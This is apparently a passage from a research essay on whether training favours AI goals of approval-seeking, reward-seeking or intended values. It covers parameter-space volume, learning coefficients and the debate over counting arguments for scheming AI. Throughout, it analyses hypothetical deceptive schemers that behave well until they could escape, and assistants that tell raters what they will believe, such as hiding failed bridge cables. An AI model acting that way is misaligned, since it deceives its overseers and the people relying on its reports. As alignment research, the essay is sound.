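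So functions that each have an 83-bit advantage can still be unlikely as a group. Comparing the simplest approval-seeking function with the simplest intended-value function isn't enough, because the volume of each goal also depends on how many functions it covers. A weak bias would also give more volume to functions that fit the training data but pursue none of the three goals on new inputs.

### The learning coefficient

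Nobody can count functions in a large network this way, because almost every random draw produces nonsense. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, instead measures the volume around a solution that training has already found. Let the loss be the error that training reduces. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the solution's is roughly

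V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

for small ε, leaving out a slowly changing logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Each time we halve ε, the volume shrinks by λ bits, so a smaller λ means more volume at small ε.

If the loss rises with the square of a weight's distance from its best value, the weight can move by about √ε and adds 1/2 to λ. A weight that can vary freely adds nothing. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, illustrate this with three two-weight landscapes. λ is 1 in a bowl, where both weights matter, 1/2 in a valley, where one is free, and 1/4 in a landscape with a more complicated flat region. At ε = 2^(−20), and ignoring constants, these solutions take 20, 10 and 5 bits to specify.

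Small differences in λ can produce very large odds. If one solution has λ = 1,000 and another has λ = 1,010, then at ε = 0.001 the odds favour the first by 1,000^10 to 1, or about 100 bits. This again ignores the constant c, which could matter as much as λ when ε isn't very small.

Urdshals and colleagues proved that volume corresponds to a kind of description length, using a code that gives shorter descriptions to hypotheses that take up more volume. With n data points, the description length of a good enough hypothesis is λ log n to leading order. The network's architecture acts as the programming language, so the result doesn't imply that the same hypothesis would be short in Python.

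They also tested whether λ tracks how well real models compress. They took checkpoints from the training of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and rounded the weights to increasingly coarse grids until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer grids. The relationship was nearly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98 for the models in their main results), though the fits left out some checkpoints. The estimates of λ are sensitive to technical settings, and nobody knows the true value for a large transformer.

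Volume also depends on how a system computes its answers. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies computers that sometimes misread their own program, where the chance of misreading each entry is a continuous parameter. Two programs with identical outputs can have different learning coefficients. With enough data, Bayesian inference then favours the neighbourhood of the program with the smaller coefficient.

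Programs that correct their own errors can need fewer bits. Let p be the chance of misreading one entry. If a single misreading spoils the answer, the error probability is proportional to p, and the loss in this model scales as its square, p². Keeping the loss below 10^(−8) then requires p to be below about 10^(−4), which takes 13.3 bits. If the program votes among several runs and fails only after two misreadings, the loss scales as p⁴, so p can be as high as about 10^(−2), which takes 6.6 bits.

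With 100 such entries, voting saves about 665 bits. The voting machinery could add as many as 50 unprotected entries before the saving disappeared. So the longer program, which votes, can have more volume than the shorter one, although voting also makes it slower. Murfet and Troiani caution that the learning coefficient is only a starting point, because smaller terms in the formula may matter a lot for programs.

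### Volume on inputs outside training

A more basic problem with using the usual learning coefficient to compare goals is that it depends on loss on the training distribution, where all three goals may do equally well. Suppose one weight affects an assistant's summaries only when a report contains bad news that the rater will miss, and no training report contains such news. Changing that weight doesn't change the training loss, so the weight adds nothing to λ. Yet its value may determine whether the assistant reports the failed cables.

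The volume that fits the training data therefore includes every network the data didn't rule out. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) points out that some of these networks compute their answers in essentially different ways. To get odds between goals, we have to divide this volume according to what the networks do on other inputs.

Bushnaq defines a volume that does this. It includes only the weight settings whose outputs match a reference function f to within ε on every possible input, or at least every input the system might meet. Write C(f, ε) for the number of bits needed to pick out this region from the whole space. Bushnaq then proves that a Bayesian learner's total expected error on n examples is at most

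(total expected error of f) + nε + C(f, ε)

The examples can come from anywhere, so the bound still holds when a system moves from short reports in training to 300-page ones. It limits the learner's total number of errors, but it doesn't determine which goal the learner has. If the intended function takes 10,000 bits to pick out, the learner could keep predicting what raters believe through thousands of informative examples, and it may never be corrected if no labels separate the goals.

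It's also unclear how closely this volume tracks description length in an ordinary programming language. Bushnaq expects that a program can imitate any network using a fixed number of extra bits, but thinks the reverse is probably false for networks in general, since some architectures can't run arbitrary programs. Transformers that write out their reasoning can, but Bushnaq was unable to prove the reverse even for them. Until someone does, we can't assume that a goal whose description is a few dozen bits shorter also takes up more volume.

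### Gradient descent and random sampling

Developers train networks by gradient descent, not by drawing random weights until one setting works, so Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the weight settings with no training error.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this assumption. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks to zero training error and counted how often each function appeared, defining a function by its labels on a small test set. They then used Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks, to estimate how often randomly sampled networks that fit the training data would produce the same function.

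The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several architectures and optimisers, on images, film reviews and radar data. Under random sampling, the probabilities of functions that fitted the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and gradient descent nearly always found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. The researchers concluded that most of the bias comes from the network, not the training algorithm. They also found smaller differences that depended on the optimiser, batch size and learning rate.

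This is good evidence that volume can rule out extremely improbable functions, but weaker evidence about which of two goals is more likely when their volumes are close. If a change of optimiser doubles the frequency of one function, that hardly matters when volumes differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it would cancel a one-bit (twofold) lead in volume.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think that real training probably doesn't sample exactly in proportion to volume. An algorithm that did so would need an unrealistically long time to explore the space, and common optimisers don't sample in proportion to volume within a single basin, the set of starting points that lead to the same low-loss region. They endorse the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a region is proportional to the volume of its basin.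 If an approval-seeking setting and an intended-value setting lie in the same basin, the weaker claim can't be used to work out which is more likely.

Their measurements fit the general picture. Networks that had overfitted their training data occupied smaller volumes than networks that generalised well, and the volume around a language model shrank as training went on. But the scale of the numbers would make goals hard to compare. They estimate the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M, a very small language model, as 1 in 10^360,000,000, which is about 1.2 billion bits. A simple version of their estimator is typically millions of orders of magnitude too low. Their improved version does better, but its error would still hide a 50-bit difference between two goals.

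A more fundamental objection comes from a comment in *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, a discussion of Bushnaq's ideas. The commenter argues that gradient descent is basically a different algorithm from random sampling, because it can only make local changes. Elsewhere, the exchange gives the example of a task where the answer depends on whether an odd number of inputs in some hidden subset are on. With 30 inputs, 30 bits are enough to specify the subset, and basic linear algebra can find it from a modest number of examples. Neural networks struggle with this task because a guess that includes all but one of the right inputs does no better than chance, so gradient descent has no gradual improvement to follow.

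Bushnaq replied that training can move locally at each step and still be well described overall as approximate Bayesian learning. The February 2025 post *Proof idea* calls gradient descent a "bargain bin" approximation. Both sides could be right about different functions. Training may favour functions roughly according to their volume when partial solutions earn reward, but it may miss a high-volume function when only the complete solution helps. An assistant can improve gradually at both predicting raters and reporting the truth, so the hidden-subset example doesn't clearly favour either goal.

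### Volume near pretrained weights

The starting distribution is different for a modern language model. Developers first pretrain it to predict an enormous amount of text, then adjust the resulting weights with ratings or rewards. The adjustment never starts from random weights, so the relevant prior is closer to

P(f | θ₀) = probability that θ₀ plus random noise computes f

where θ₀ is the pretrained weight setting. A goal could be rare across the whole of parameter space but common near θ₀, because pretraining has already built the world model that the goal requires.

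In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured how common useful changes are in this neighbourhood. They added small Gaussian noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and recorded how often the noise improved performance on a task by at least a given margin. Such improvements were more common in larger models. They were usually specialised, so the noise that most helped with one task tended to hurt others.

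The researchers then used random guessing as a training method. In one test they tried 5,000 random changes to a seven-billion-parameter model, kept the best versions and took a majority vote of their answers. Across models with up to 8 billion parameters, the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute. Part of the gain came from better formatting. The reinforcement learning models also usually gave only one answer to each question, while the guessing method used a majority vote among 50 answers.

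A smaller experiment suggests why pretraining matters. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue simple curves, then added noise to its weights. Without pretraining, the noise hardly changed the shape of the predictions. With pretraining on many kinds of curve, the noise produced many different plausible continuations, some very accurate. With pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted lines almost perfectly, and the noise produced little variety. The volume near θ₀ therefore depends on what pretraining covered.

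Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, came closest to comparing the sizes of regions for different behaviours. They studied nine behaviours in 18 models, including answering in a given language, copying the input and applying a letter cipher. For each behaviour, they trained a fixed vector to add at every layer, then scaled and rotated it to see how far it could change before the behaviour broke down. On average, at least half of the effect remained when the vector was between 0.61 and 1.86 times its trained length, or up to 50 degrees from its trained direction.

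They also ran a random search over the weights, as Gan and Isola did. Among models where the search succeeded at least once, it found an improvement for 17% of the behaviours with the widest regions and none of those with the narrowest. This supports using a region's size to predict how easily random changes will find a behaviour. But the trained vectors also produced behaviours with wider regions more reliably, so width may partly reflect how well the model can do the task. They also measured the regions in the space of added vectors, not weights, so the sizes aren't parameter-space volumes.

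### What would enlarge each goal's volume

No one has measured how much of parameter space the approval-seeking, reward-seeking and intended-value goals each occupy. Experiments so far have covered small Boolean functions, image labels and simple behaviours of language models. Their results suggest what to look for, but not how likely a trained AI is to have each goal.

Approval would have a large volume if pretraining had already built a detailed model of what people believe, and if many small changes could connect that model to the output. The volume would also be larger if raters accepted a wide range of answers, because the weights that predict their opinions would then need less precision. It would be smaller if the rater had unusual and exacting tastes, because satisfying that rater would constrain more weights.

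Reward-seeking would take up more volume if one general mechanism for working out the score could replace separate habits for many tasks, since the weights behind those habits would then be free to vary. It would take up less if the mechanism had to be precise. An assistant has to get the limit right to exploit the fifty-word bug, but one that prefers short summaries can be off by a few words.

The intended goal could benefit most from redundancy. For example, a failed cable may show up in a report's table, photograph and repair order, and a system that combines all three can tolerate errors in how it handles any one. That tolerance would give the intended goal more volume than the length of its program suggests. Other goals may share this advantage, since there may also be several clues to what a rater will believe. The intended goal also has to connect correctly to many human concepts,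 and weight settings that get only the tested concepts right would fit the training data without having that goal.

Researchers could at least try to measure the relative volumes near a pretrained model. They could add random noise to the weights thousands of times and keep the versions that still summarise ordinary reports well. They could then test these versions on reports where the truth, the rater's likely belief and the recorded score call for different summaries. If 160 of 200 versions wrote what the rater would believe and 40 reported the cables, the local odds would be 4 to 1, or 2 bits, in favour of approval over the intended goal.

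With 5,000 draws, this test would probably miss any goal much rarer than 1 in 5,000, so it couldn't measure a gap of more than about 12 bits. The result would also depend on the amount of noise, because with very little noise nearly every version would keep the pretrained model's tendency. And a version that wrote the rater-pleasing summary might only have learned to trust opening pages, so the researchers would need varied tests before attributing the behaviour to a goal.

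## Finding the prior hidden in a counting argument

Without measured volumes, arguments about AI goals often rely on a rough count of possibilities instead. The best-known one holds that far more goals would make a system a schemer than anything else, so training will probably produce a schemer. A count like this gives a probability only if each counted item has a weight, and authors often leave the weights unstated. Three questions usually bring them out:

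1. What is the author counting: goals, functions, programs or weight settings?
2. How much weight does each one get?
3. Would the conclusion survive if we counted something else or changed the weights?

Counting works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance and most lose, so any given ticket will probably lose. It doesn't work for a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong, but we can be confident that it is close to 0.6 because the tosses have made values near 0.6 much more probable than the rest. A reader used both examples in a later discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the 2024 essay in which Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against the counting argument for schemers.

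### More schemers than anything else

Carlsmith set out the counting argument that Belrose and Pope attacked. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. A training saint has to value gold coins, and a reward-on-the-episode seeker has to value reward. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because behaving well for now would serve any of these. The models that earn high reward therefore include more schemers than saints or reward seekers and, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

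Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, but he relies on a different one. The strict argument counts individual models, and its conclusion follows if SGD is equally likely to select each of them. That assumption could mean that the models all earn the same reward and suit SGD's inductive biases equally well, or that some suit SGD better but we don't know which, so we treat them all alike. Carlsmith hesitates over both readings because schemers differ from other models as a class, and the difference may affect what SGD selects.

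Carlsmith compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Suppose Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. Equal weight on restaurants gives a 10/12 (83%) chance that he ate Chinese food, while equal weight on cuisines gives 33%. If Bob picks a cuisine first, the number of restaurants serving each cuisine matters much less. Carlsmith thinks it still matters a little, since a cuisine with more restaurants offers more variation in quality.

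Carlsmith is persuaded by a "hazy" version of the argument. He thinks that many goals would lead to scheming, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids schemers, we should take the possibility seriously. He wouldn't say the same of a model that games its training to get the lab's staff a pay rise, so the number of goals matters to him, but he doesn't convert it into odds. *Summing up Scheming AIs section 5* again declines to set credences in proportion to a count, but still treats the hazy sense that many goals lead to scheming as cause for alarm.

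Giving a class of n goals a weight of n^α would make the haziness explicit, though Carlsmith doesn't propose this. Setting α = 1 gives the strict argument, and α = 0 gives every class the same weight. If there are 1,024 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like, the odds in favour of schemers are 1,024 to 1 at α = 1, 32 to 1 at α = 0.5 and 2 to 1 at α = 0.1. Without a number like α, the hazy argument gives a reason to investigate schemers but no estimate of how likely they are.

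### Hubinger's ranking under two priors

Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* ranks models by simplicity and by speed. Counting or directly comparing final models makes sense only to the extent that training has low path dependence, meaning that similar runs converge on much the same simple solution. If path dependence is high, similar runs can end in very different models, so we have to study the route that training takes. The talk considers both cases, and Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

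The talk borrows an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about three people who follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal follows it because he fears punishment, whatever else he cares about. Pascal stands for the deceptive model, and the other two for aligned ones.

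Hubinger counts one Christ, because only one set of values matches God's. There are several Luthers, because each could point to a different but equivalent copy of the Bible. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal could have almost any long-term goal. Specifying some member of a larger class takes fewer bits, so simplicity favours the Pascals, which are the deceptive models. A penalty on computation favours the aligned models, because they don't need the extra reasoning that deception requires, and a strong enough penalty reverses the ranking.

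Carlsmith notes that people sometimes present the strict counting argument as an argument from simplicity. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explained the link in the later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay. "The goal is helpfulness" is a longer string than "The goal is". If a program contains only the shorter string, whatever random bits come next in memory become its goal. "Helpfulness" has eleven letters, or 88 bits at eight bits each. Only one of the 2^88 possible settings of those bits spells "helpfulness", so counting settings gives the same odds as comparing lengths.

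But the two methods agree only if the 88 bits are set purely at random. Training might instead fill them with whatever concept it has used most often, and then the number of other possible strings would hardly matter.

The ranking also leaves out approval. In the analogy, an approval-seeker would only want God to think well of him, and since an omniscient God can't be fooled, he would behave exactly like Luther. Hubinger similarly assumes that training is varied and demanding enough that every model under comparison performs perfectly and fully understands what the designers want. Seeking approval and having the intended values lead to different behavior only where raters can be wrong.

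### The addition example

Belrose and Pope answered the strict argument with one of the same form whose conclusion is false. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits (fits the training examples but fails on new ones) can do almost anything on new inputs. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

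Their numbers come from a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function gives one of these sums as the answer to each problem, so the number of functions is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

The training set fixed the answers to 992 problems. The number of functions that get all of those right is

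19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

Real networks learn to add, but if each of these functions had equal weight, we would expect the trained network to get about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million problems right by luck. Belrose and Pope report that the share of functions with more than 50% accuracy is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. A calculation using logarithms gives roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000.

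Giving every function equal weight also predicts that larger networks will generalise worse, because they can compute more functions. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better if developers scale the starting weights and learning rate properly. Networks also generalise well despite being able to represent functions that fit the training data and generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a reward for failing on held-out data and got networks with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on the same task, even though many of the bad networks were nearby in parameter space.

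The overfitting argument therefore counts functions and weights them equally. Its conclusion changes if we instead weight each program by 2^(−length), with length in bits. The 992 training answers contain 992 × log2(19,999) ≈ 14,200 bits of information, so programs that get them right by luck have a combined weight of about 2^(−14,200). Suppose the shortest program for addition is 1,000 bits long. Its weight is 2^(−1,000), which is larger by a factor of about 2^13,200.

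The change does not rule out every wrong function, however. A program that adds correctly unless both numbers are above 9,900 might take only 50 bits more than plain addition. A random set of 992 problems will probably contain no such pair, so the program would fit the data and its only penalty would be the extra 50 bits. Approval-seeking is more like this program than like a random table of answers, because it follows a simple rule that matches the intended goal throughout training and departs from it on one kind of input. The success of networks at addition is strong evidence against giving every function equal weight, but it provides little evidence about whether a network will learn to seek approval or to hold the intended values.

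A game-playing agent trained by Langosco and colleagues learned a wrong rule of this simple kind. They rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and it learned to go right. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. So the agent learned a simple wrong policy until the data ruled it out, but it never learned any of the huge number of arbitrary policies that also fitted its training.

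Belrose and Pope go further, arguing that deep learning must be strongly biased towards generalising as people want, because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. A commenter objected that this usefulness is partly due to developers, who respond to bad generalisation by working out what was missing from the data, collecting more and trying again. The products that reach the market are the ones where this worked. Developers can correct a model's goals in the same way only if they notice the failure, and a rater who never reaches the appendix of the bridge report won't notice it.

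### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments go wrong by using the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. They say the principle works for coins and dice because people designed them to behave that way.

The answer also depends on how we describe the outcomes. A falling die can rotate to any angle, and if we give every angle equal weight, we should expect it to often come to rest on an edge or a corner. If we describe the outcomes as "six" and "not six", equal weight gives a 50% chance of a six. Belrose and Pope also cite the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory paradox. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. Equal weight on side lengths gives a 1/2 chance that the next cube's side is under half a metre. A cube has a side under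 half a metre exactly when its volume is under one-eighth of a cubic metre, so equal weight on volumes gives a chance of 1/8.

The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to defend the principle of indifference by applying it only to variables that explain the others. This could defend the count of schemers against the comparison with addition. If a system had a "goal slot", separate from the machinery that pursues whatever goal is in it, its goal would explain its behaviour. We could then spread probability evenly over goals without doing the same for functions.

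Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view. They also doubt that trained networks have goal slots, because a system whose goal could be swapped for any other would have to keep a lot of information useless for its current goal. They expect networks to learn many habits that apply in particular contexts, and people may then summarise those habits as a goal.

Even an explicit objective may not determine what a system does. In Belrose and Pope's example, a hospital's planning system generates N plans with a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If N is very large, the chosen plan might be for staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope expect odd plans that exploit the classifier, not cunning plots to prevent lawsuits. The objective acts like a Bayesian update on the language model's prior over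 plans, so we would learn little about the system's behaviour by counting the possible objectives.

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but thought it was incomplete. If we know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, most people would put the chance that it is any particular resident near 1 in 1,000, even though nobody designed the town to make this true. Carlsmith wanted an account of such cases that explained why similar reasoning fails for schemers.

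He also extended the story of Bob to a town with 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, where we learn that Bob spent Saturday afternoon playing golf. Counting venues would have led us to expect the cinema, but we can infer almost nothing from that mistake about where he had dinner. Similarly, if we learn that SGD doesn't overfit, we can rule out one set of preferences, but we still don't know which goals SGD favours. To use this evidence against schemers, we would need a property that SGD favours and schemers lack. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but a preference for simplicity may favour schemers.

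### Counting programs and weight settings

Hubinger replied that nobody should count functions. He wrote that his own arguments had always been about programs, written as strings of bits, or parameterizations, meaning weight settings.

He illustrated the mistake with a puzzle about a learner that sees some points on a line. The mistaken argument is that the learner will memorise the points, because there are countless ways to memorise them and do something arbitrary elsewhere, but only one way to implement a line. In fact there are many ways to implement a line, because a short program for one leaves room for any number of unused bits.

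Another commenter applied this to a network with one megabyte of memory, or 8 million bits. A table of the training data that fills half the memory leaves room for 2^4,000,000 variants, while a simple one-kilobyte rule leaves room for 2^7,992,000. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will generalise, by odds of 2^3,992,000 to 1.

The same method can still favour schemers. Suppose the simplest aligned goal takes 40 bits to specify and each schemer-like goal takes 50. The aligned goal is then 2^10 times as likely as any single schemer-like goal. But if there are 2^20 schemer-like goals, schemers as a group are 2^10 times as likely as the aligned goal. One reply pointed out that this kind of calculation assumes a single non-scheming goal. A world model may represent many things that track reward closely, and each could be the goal of a model that performs well without scheming.

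Belrose objected that this is no longer indifference, because a prior that halves with each bit strongly favours short programs. Hubinger answered that the halving follows from treating each new bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both descriptions are accurate, since giving bit values equal probability gives functions very unequal probabilities. Belrose's more serious objection was that nothing shows trained networks follow such a prior. The claim that more weight settings lead to scheming than to honesty is empirical, and it could easily be false.

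Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had read a draft of the essay, agreed with Hubinger that it is much better to count weight settings than functions. But he doubted that Hubinger had ever counted them. The talk's claim that there is only one Christ can't be about weight settings, because swapping two hidden units gives a different setting with the same behaviour. Hubinger also admitted that we don't understand parameter space well enough to do the count effectively. Turner concluded that counting arguments provide roughly zero evidence that ordinary pretraining and light RLHF will produce schemers. Repairing the argument would require estimating the volume of parameter space that leads to scheming.

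Hubinger replied that the talk was an informal summary, and conceded that few people had published careful formal versions. He defended formal models as a way to catch errors in reasoning, even when their assumptions are wrong. Turner thought the symbols had obscured the argument and given it unearned credibility. Belrose asked for a count based on the Gaussian-process approximation to wide networks. Hubinger said he liked exactly this sort of count, but that it is hard to connect such a low-level prior to something like deception.

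The three largely agree that the object to study is volume in parameter space, though Belrose wouldn't call an estimate of volume a counting argument. They disagree about how much anyone can say about that volume before measuring it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought the comparison with overfitting attacked a weak version of the counting argument, since people who talk about "bits" and "complexity in terms of the world model" clearly don't mean that every function gets equal weight. But he also found Hubinger's written arguments vague and wrong in places, and had more sympathy for the doubts about goal slots.

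Greenblatt suggested a different intuition behind the count. A capable network has to make many long-range predictions, but it needs to compute only one signal that tracks reward almost perfectly. Suppose a goal is chosen by reading a random combination of the network's internal signals, of which 1,000 are long-range predictions and one tracks reward. If all of these signals have equal weight, a long-range goal is 1,000 times as likely as one that tracks reward. If the reward signal has 1,000 times the weight of each of the others, the two kinds of goal are equally likely. Greenblatt allowed that the total weight on goals that track reward might match or exceed the weight on long-term goals.

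### The critics' own prior

Refuting a counting argument removes one reason to expect schemers, but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Odds of about 1,000 to 1 against scheming, or 10 bits, have to come from another prior.

There are two main arguments that the prior disfavours scheming. One draws on research suggesting that deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. The other draws on a bias towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues show that it could escape, so this bias should count against scheming.

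The first is a kind of depth prior, and the second is a prior over functions that favours smooth ones. Both are more closely connected to real networks than a prior that weights all functions equally. But Belrose and Pope discuss them only briefly and do not estimate how many bits either contributes. A schemer that behaves well in almost every situation might also need only a small departure from a smooth function.

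In the bridge example, a bias towards low-frequency functions could favour approval over the intended goal. If two numbers in the 300-page report's appendix table change so that two cables fall below the legal limit, the intended summary has to change from "passed" to a warning, while the approval-seeking summary stays the same. If a report contains 300 facts that matter and the rater reads only ten, the intended summary depends on 290 facts that need not affect the approval-seeking summary. But how smooth a function is in the network's actual inputs may not track the number of facts it depends on, so the example suggests which goal the bias favours but not by how many bits.

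Belrose and Pope prefer to treat an AI as something that imitates patterns in its training data, and to predict its goals from the behaviour in those data. This doesn't settle the comparison either, because summaries that are both accurate and pleasing to the rater fit both goals. They list as an open question which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

### Random draws from the space of minds

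The dispute returned in May 2026, when a post on the forum LessWrong compared counting arguments to Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means:

- If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the chance is 1/3.
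- If we pick a radius and then a random point on it for the chord to cross at right angles, the chance is 1/2.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

According to the post, "random goal" is just as ambiguous until we specify the process that generates goals. A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space we chose, unless we deliberately built a lot of information about those goals into the space. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and offered a counterexample. Most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse might produce legless blobs of brain, but evolution gave mice legs because legs were useful. The author still accepted that counting arguments give some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they resemble how developers train systems.

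In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges applies a similar criticism to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that superintelligent AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky points out that a trillion bits can specify up to two to the trillionth power different minds, so minds with almost any consistent property exist among them. That is a good argument that a dangerous mind is possible. To conclude that we will probably build one, we also need to know how likely we are to build each mind, and Gyges reads Yudkowsky as assuming something close to a random draw.

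Gyges compares this argument to the creationist argument that proteins can't have evolved because nearly all amino acid sequences are useless. Evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins for seeing red and green, for instance, are about 96% similar. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and data that people wrote, so Gyges expects their next systems to resemble what they already have.

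Giving more weight to minds near existing ones is also a prior. It makes a paperclip-maximiser much less likely than a random draw would. It doesn't obviously favour intended values over approval, because human writing contains plenty of both honesty and flattery.

### Applying the counts to the three goals

Suppose the prior gives every function equal weight, and there are 1,000 reports outside the training data, each containing bad news that the rater will miss. Each summary can only be "passed" or a warning, so there are 2^1,000 functions from these reports to summaries. One always outputs "passed", as an approval-seeker would, and one always outputs the warning, as the intended goal requires. The odds between these two are 1 to 1, but each has only 2^(−1,000) of the total weight. Nearly all the weight is on functions that output "passed" for some reports and a warning for others, with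 no pattern.

Even the tie holds only if the goals are equally strict. If 20 different wordings of each of the 1,000 summaries would please the rater and only ten would satisfy the designers, approval covers 2^1,000 times as many functions. Weighting functions equally therefore favors whichever goal is easier to satisfy. It also can't distinguish approval from reward where both lead to the same summaries, since they are then the same function.

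Equal weight on goals has a different problem, which is that the weights depend on how finely we divide each goal. If we list approval, reward and intended values, each gets 1/3. But approval could mean what this rater will believe, what an average rater will believe, what the rater would endorse after an hour's thought, or what the rater's employer would endorse. If we list these separately, approval gets 4/6 and the other two get 1/6 each. We could just as easily divide intended values into accuracy, usefulness to the reader, the designers' written instructions and so on. With eight versions of intended values, four of approval and one of reward, intended values get 8/13.

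Turner recalled Hubinger saying that there are "more" sycophants but only "one" saint. This claim would bear directly on whether a trained AI is expected to seek approval or hold the intended values, but it depends on the same choice about how to divide sycophants and saints when counting them. Hubinger's analogy counts several Luthers, each with a different but equivalent Bible, all of them aligned.

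A description-length prior is less affected by how finely we divide a goal. Suppose approval takes 20 bits to specify, and choosing one of four versions takes two more. Each version has a weight of 2^(−22), and the four together have 4 × 2^(−22) = 2^(−20), the same weight approval had before we divided it. Dividing a goal more finely adds no weight if each version needs enough extra bits to specify it. But we still have to know that approval takes 20 bits, so counting bits replaces one unknown with another.

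Adding schemers doesn't help rank the three goals. Suppose there are 1,000 schemer-like goals and one version each of approval, reward and intended values. If every goal has equal prior probability, the schemers together get 1,000/1,003 and the other three get 1/1,003 each. The odds between approval and intended values are 1 to 1 with or without the schemers. The argument relies only on the premise that non-scheming goals are specific, which is true of both approval and intended values.

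In a footnote, Carlsmith cites an argument by the AI safety researcher Mark Xu that a powerful model will optimise for many things as means to its final goal. So most models that optimise for any given objective will do so as a means to something else. By Xu's count, an assistant that works hard to please its raters is more likely to be a schemer than to want approval for its own sake. This count again gives every possible final goal the same weight.

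The table applies the three questions to each argument.

| Text | What the author counts | Weighting | Conclusion | What would flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, strict version | individual models | equal | SGD probably selects a schemer | a class that SGD favours as a whole |
| Carlsmith, hazy version | "ways" to be a schemer | unspecified, but rises with the number | schemers deserve substantial weight | good evidence that training avoids schemers |
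| Hubinger, 2022 | ways to belong to each class | roughly equal | deceptive models are simplest | a strong enough penalty on computation |
| Belrose and Pope, addition example | functions | equal | nearly every network overfits, which is false | weighting by program length or volume |
| Belrose and Pope, positive case | functions and chains of reasoning | more for smooth functions and shallow reasoning | scheming has a chance of 0.1% or less | biases worth much less than 10 bits |
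| Hubinger, 2024 | programs or weight settings | halves with each bit, for programs | networks generalise, but schemers remain likely | many short goals that don't involve scheming |
| Greenblatt | signals inside a network | equal for each signal | long-range goals are plausible | a much stronger signal for reward |
| Yudkowsky, as Gyges reads him | possible minds | close to equal | AI is almost certainly hostile | more weight on minds close to human data |

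## One example worked under every prior

Take a system that answers questions about bridge inspection reports, such as whether any cable is below the legal limit. It has already built a world model, and training now has to add a read-out that turns the contents of that model into an answer. Three read-outs fit the training answers equally well. The figures below are illustrative and cover only what each read-out needs on top of the world model:

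- The approval read-out gives the answer that the rater will believe. It takes 1,000 bits to describe and 1,000,000 operations per answer, because it works through the rater's reasoning.
- The intended read-out translates what the world model represents about the cables. It takes 10,000 bits, because it needs rules for many human terms, but only 10,000 operations, because it looks up facts that the model has already worked out.
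- The reward read-out gives the answer that will get the highest recorded score. It takes 1,200 bits and 1,001,000 operations.

The bit figures for approval and the intended goal are Christiano's. The reward figures assume that a person judges each answer and software stores the judgement. The reward read-out then has to do everything the approval read-out does, and also pick out the stored number (200 bits) and apply the software's rule to the rater's opinion (1,000 operations). Reward therefore scores slightly worse than approval until we change the grader.

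### From bits alone to bits plus computation

Under description length alone, approval beats the intended goal by 9,000 bits and reward by 200.

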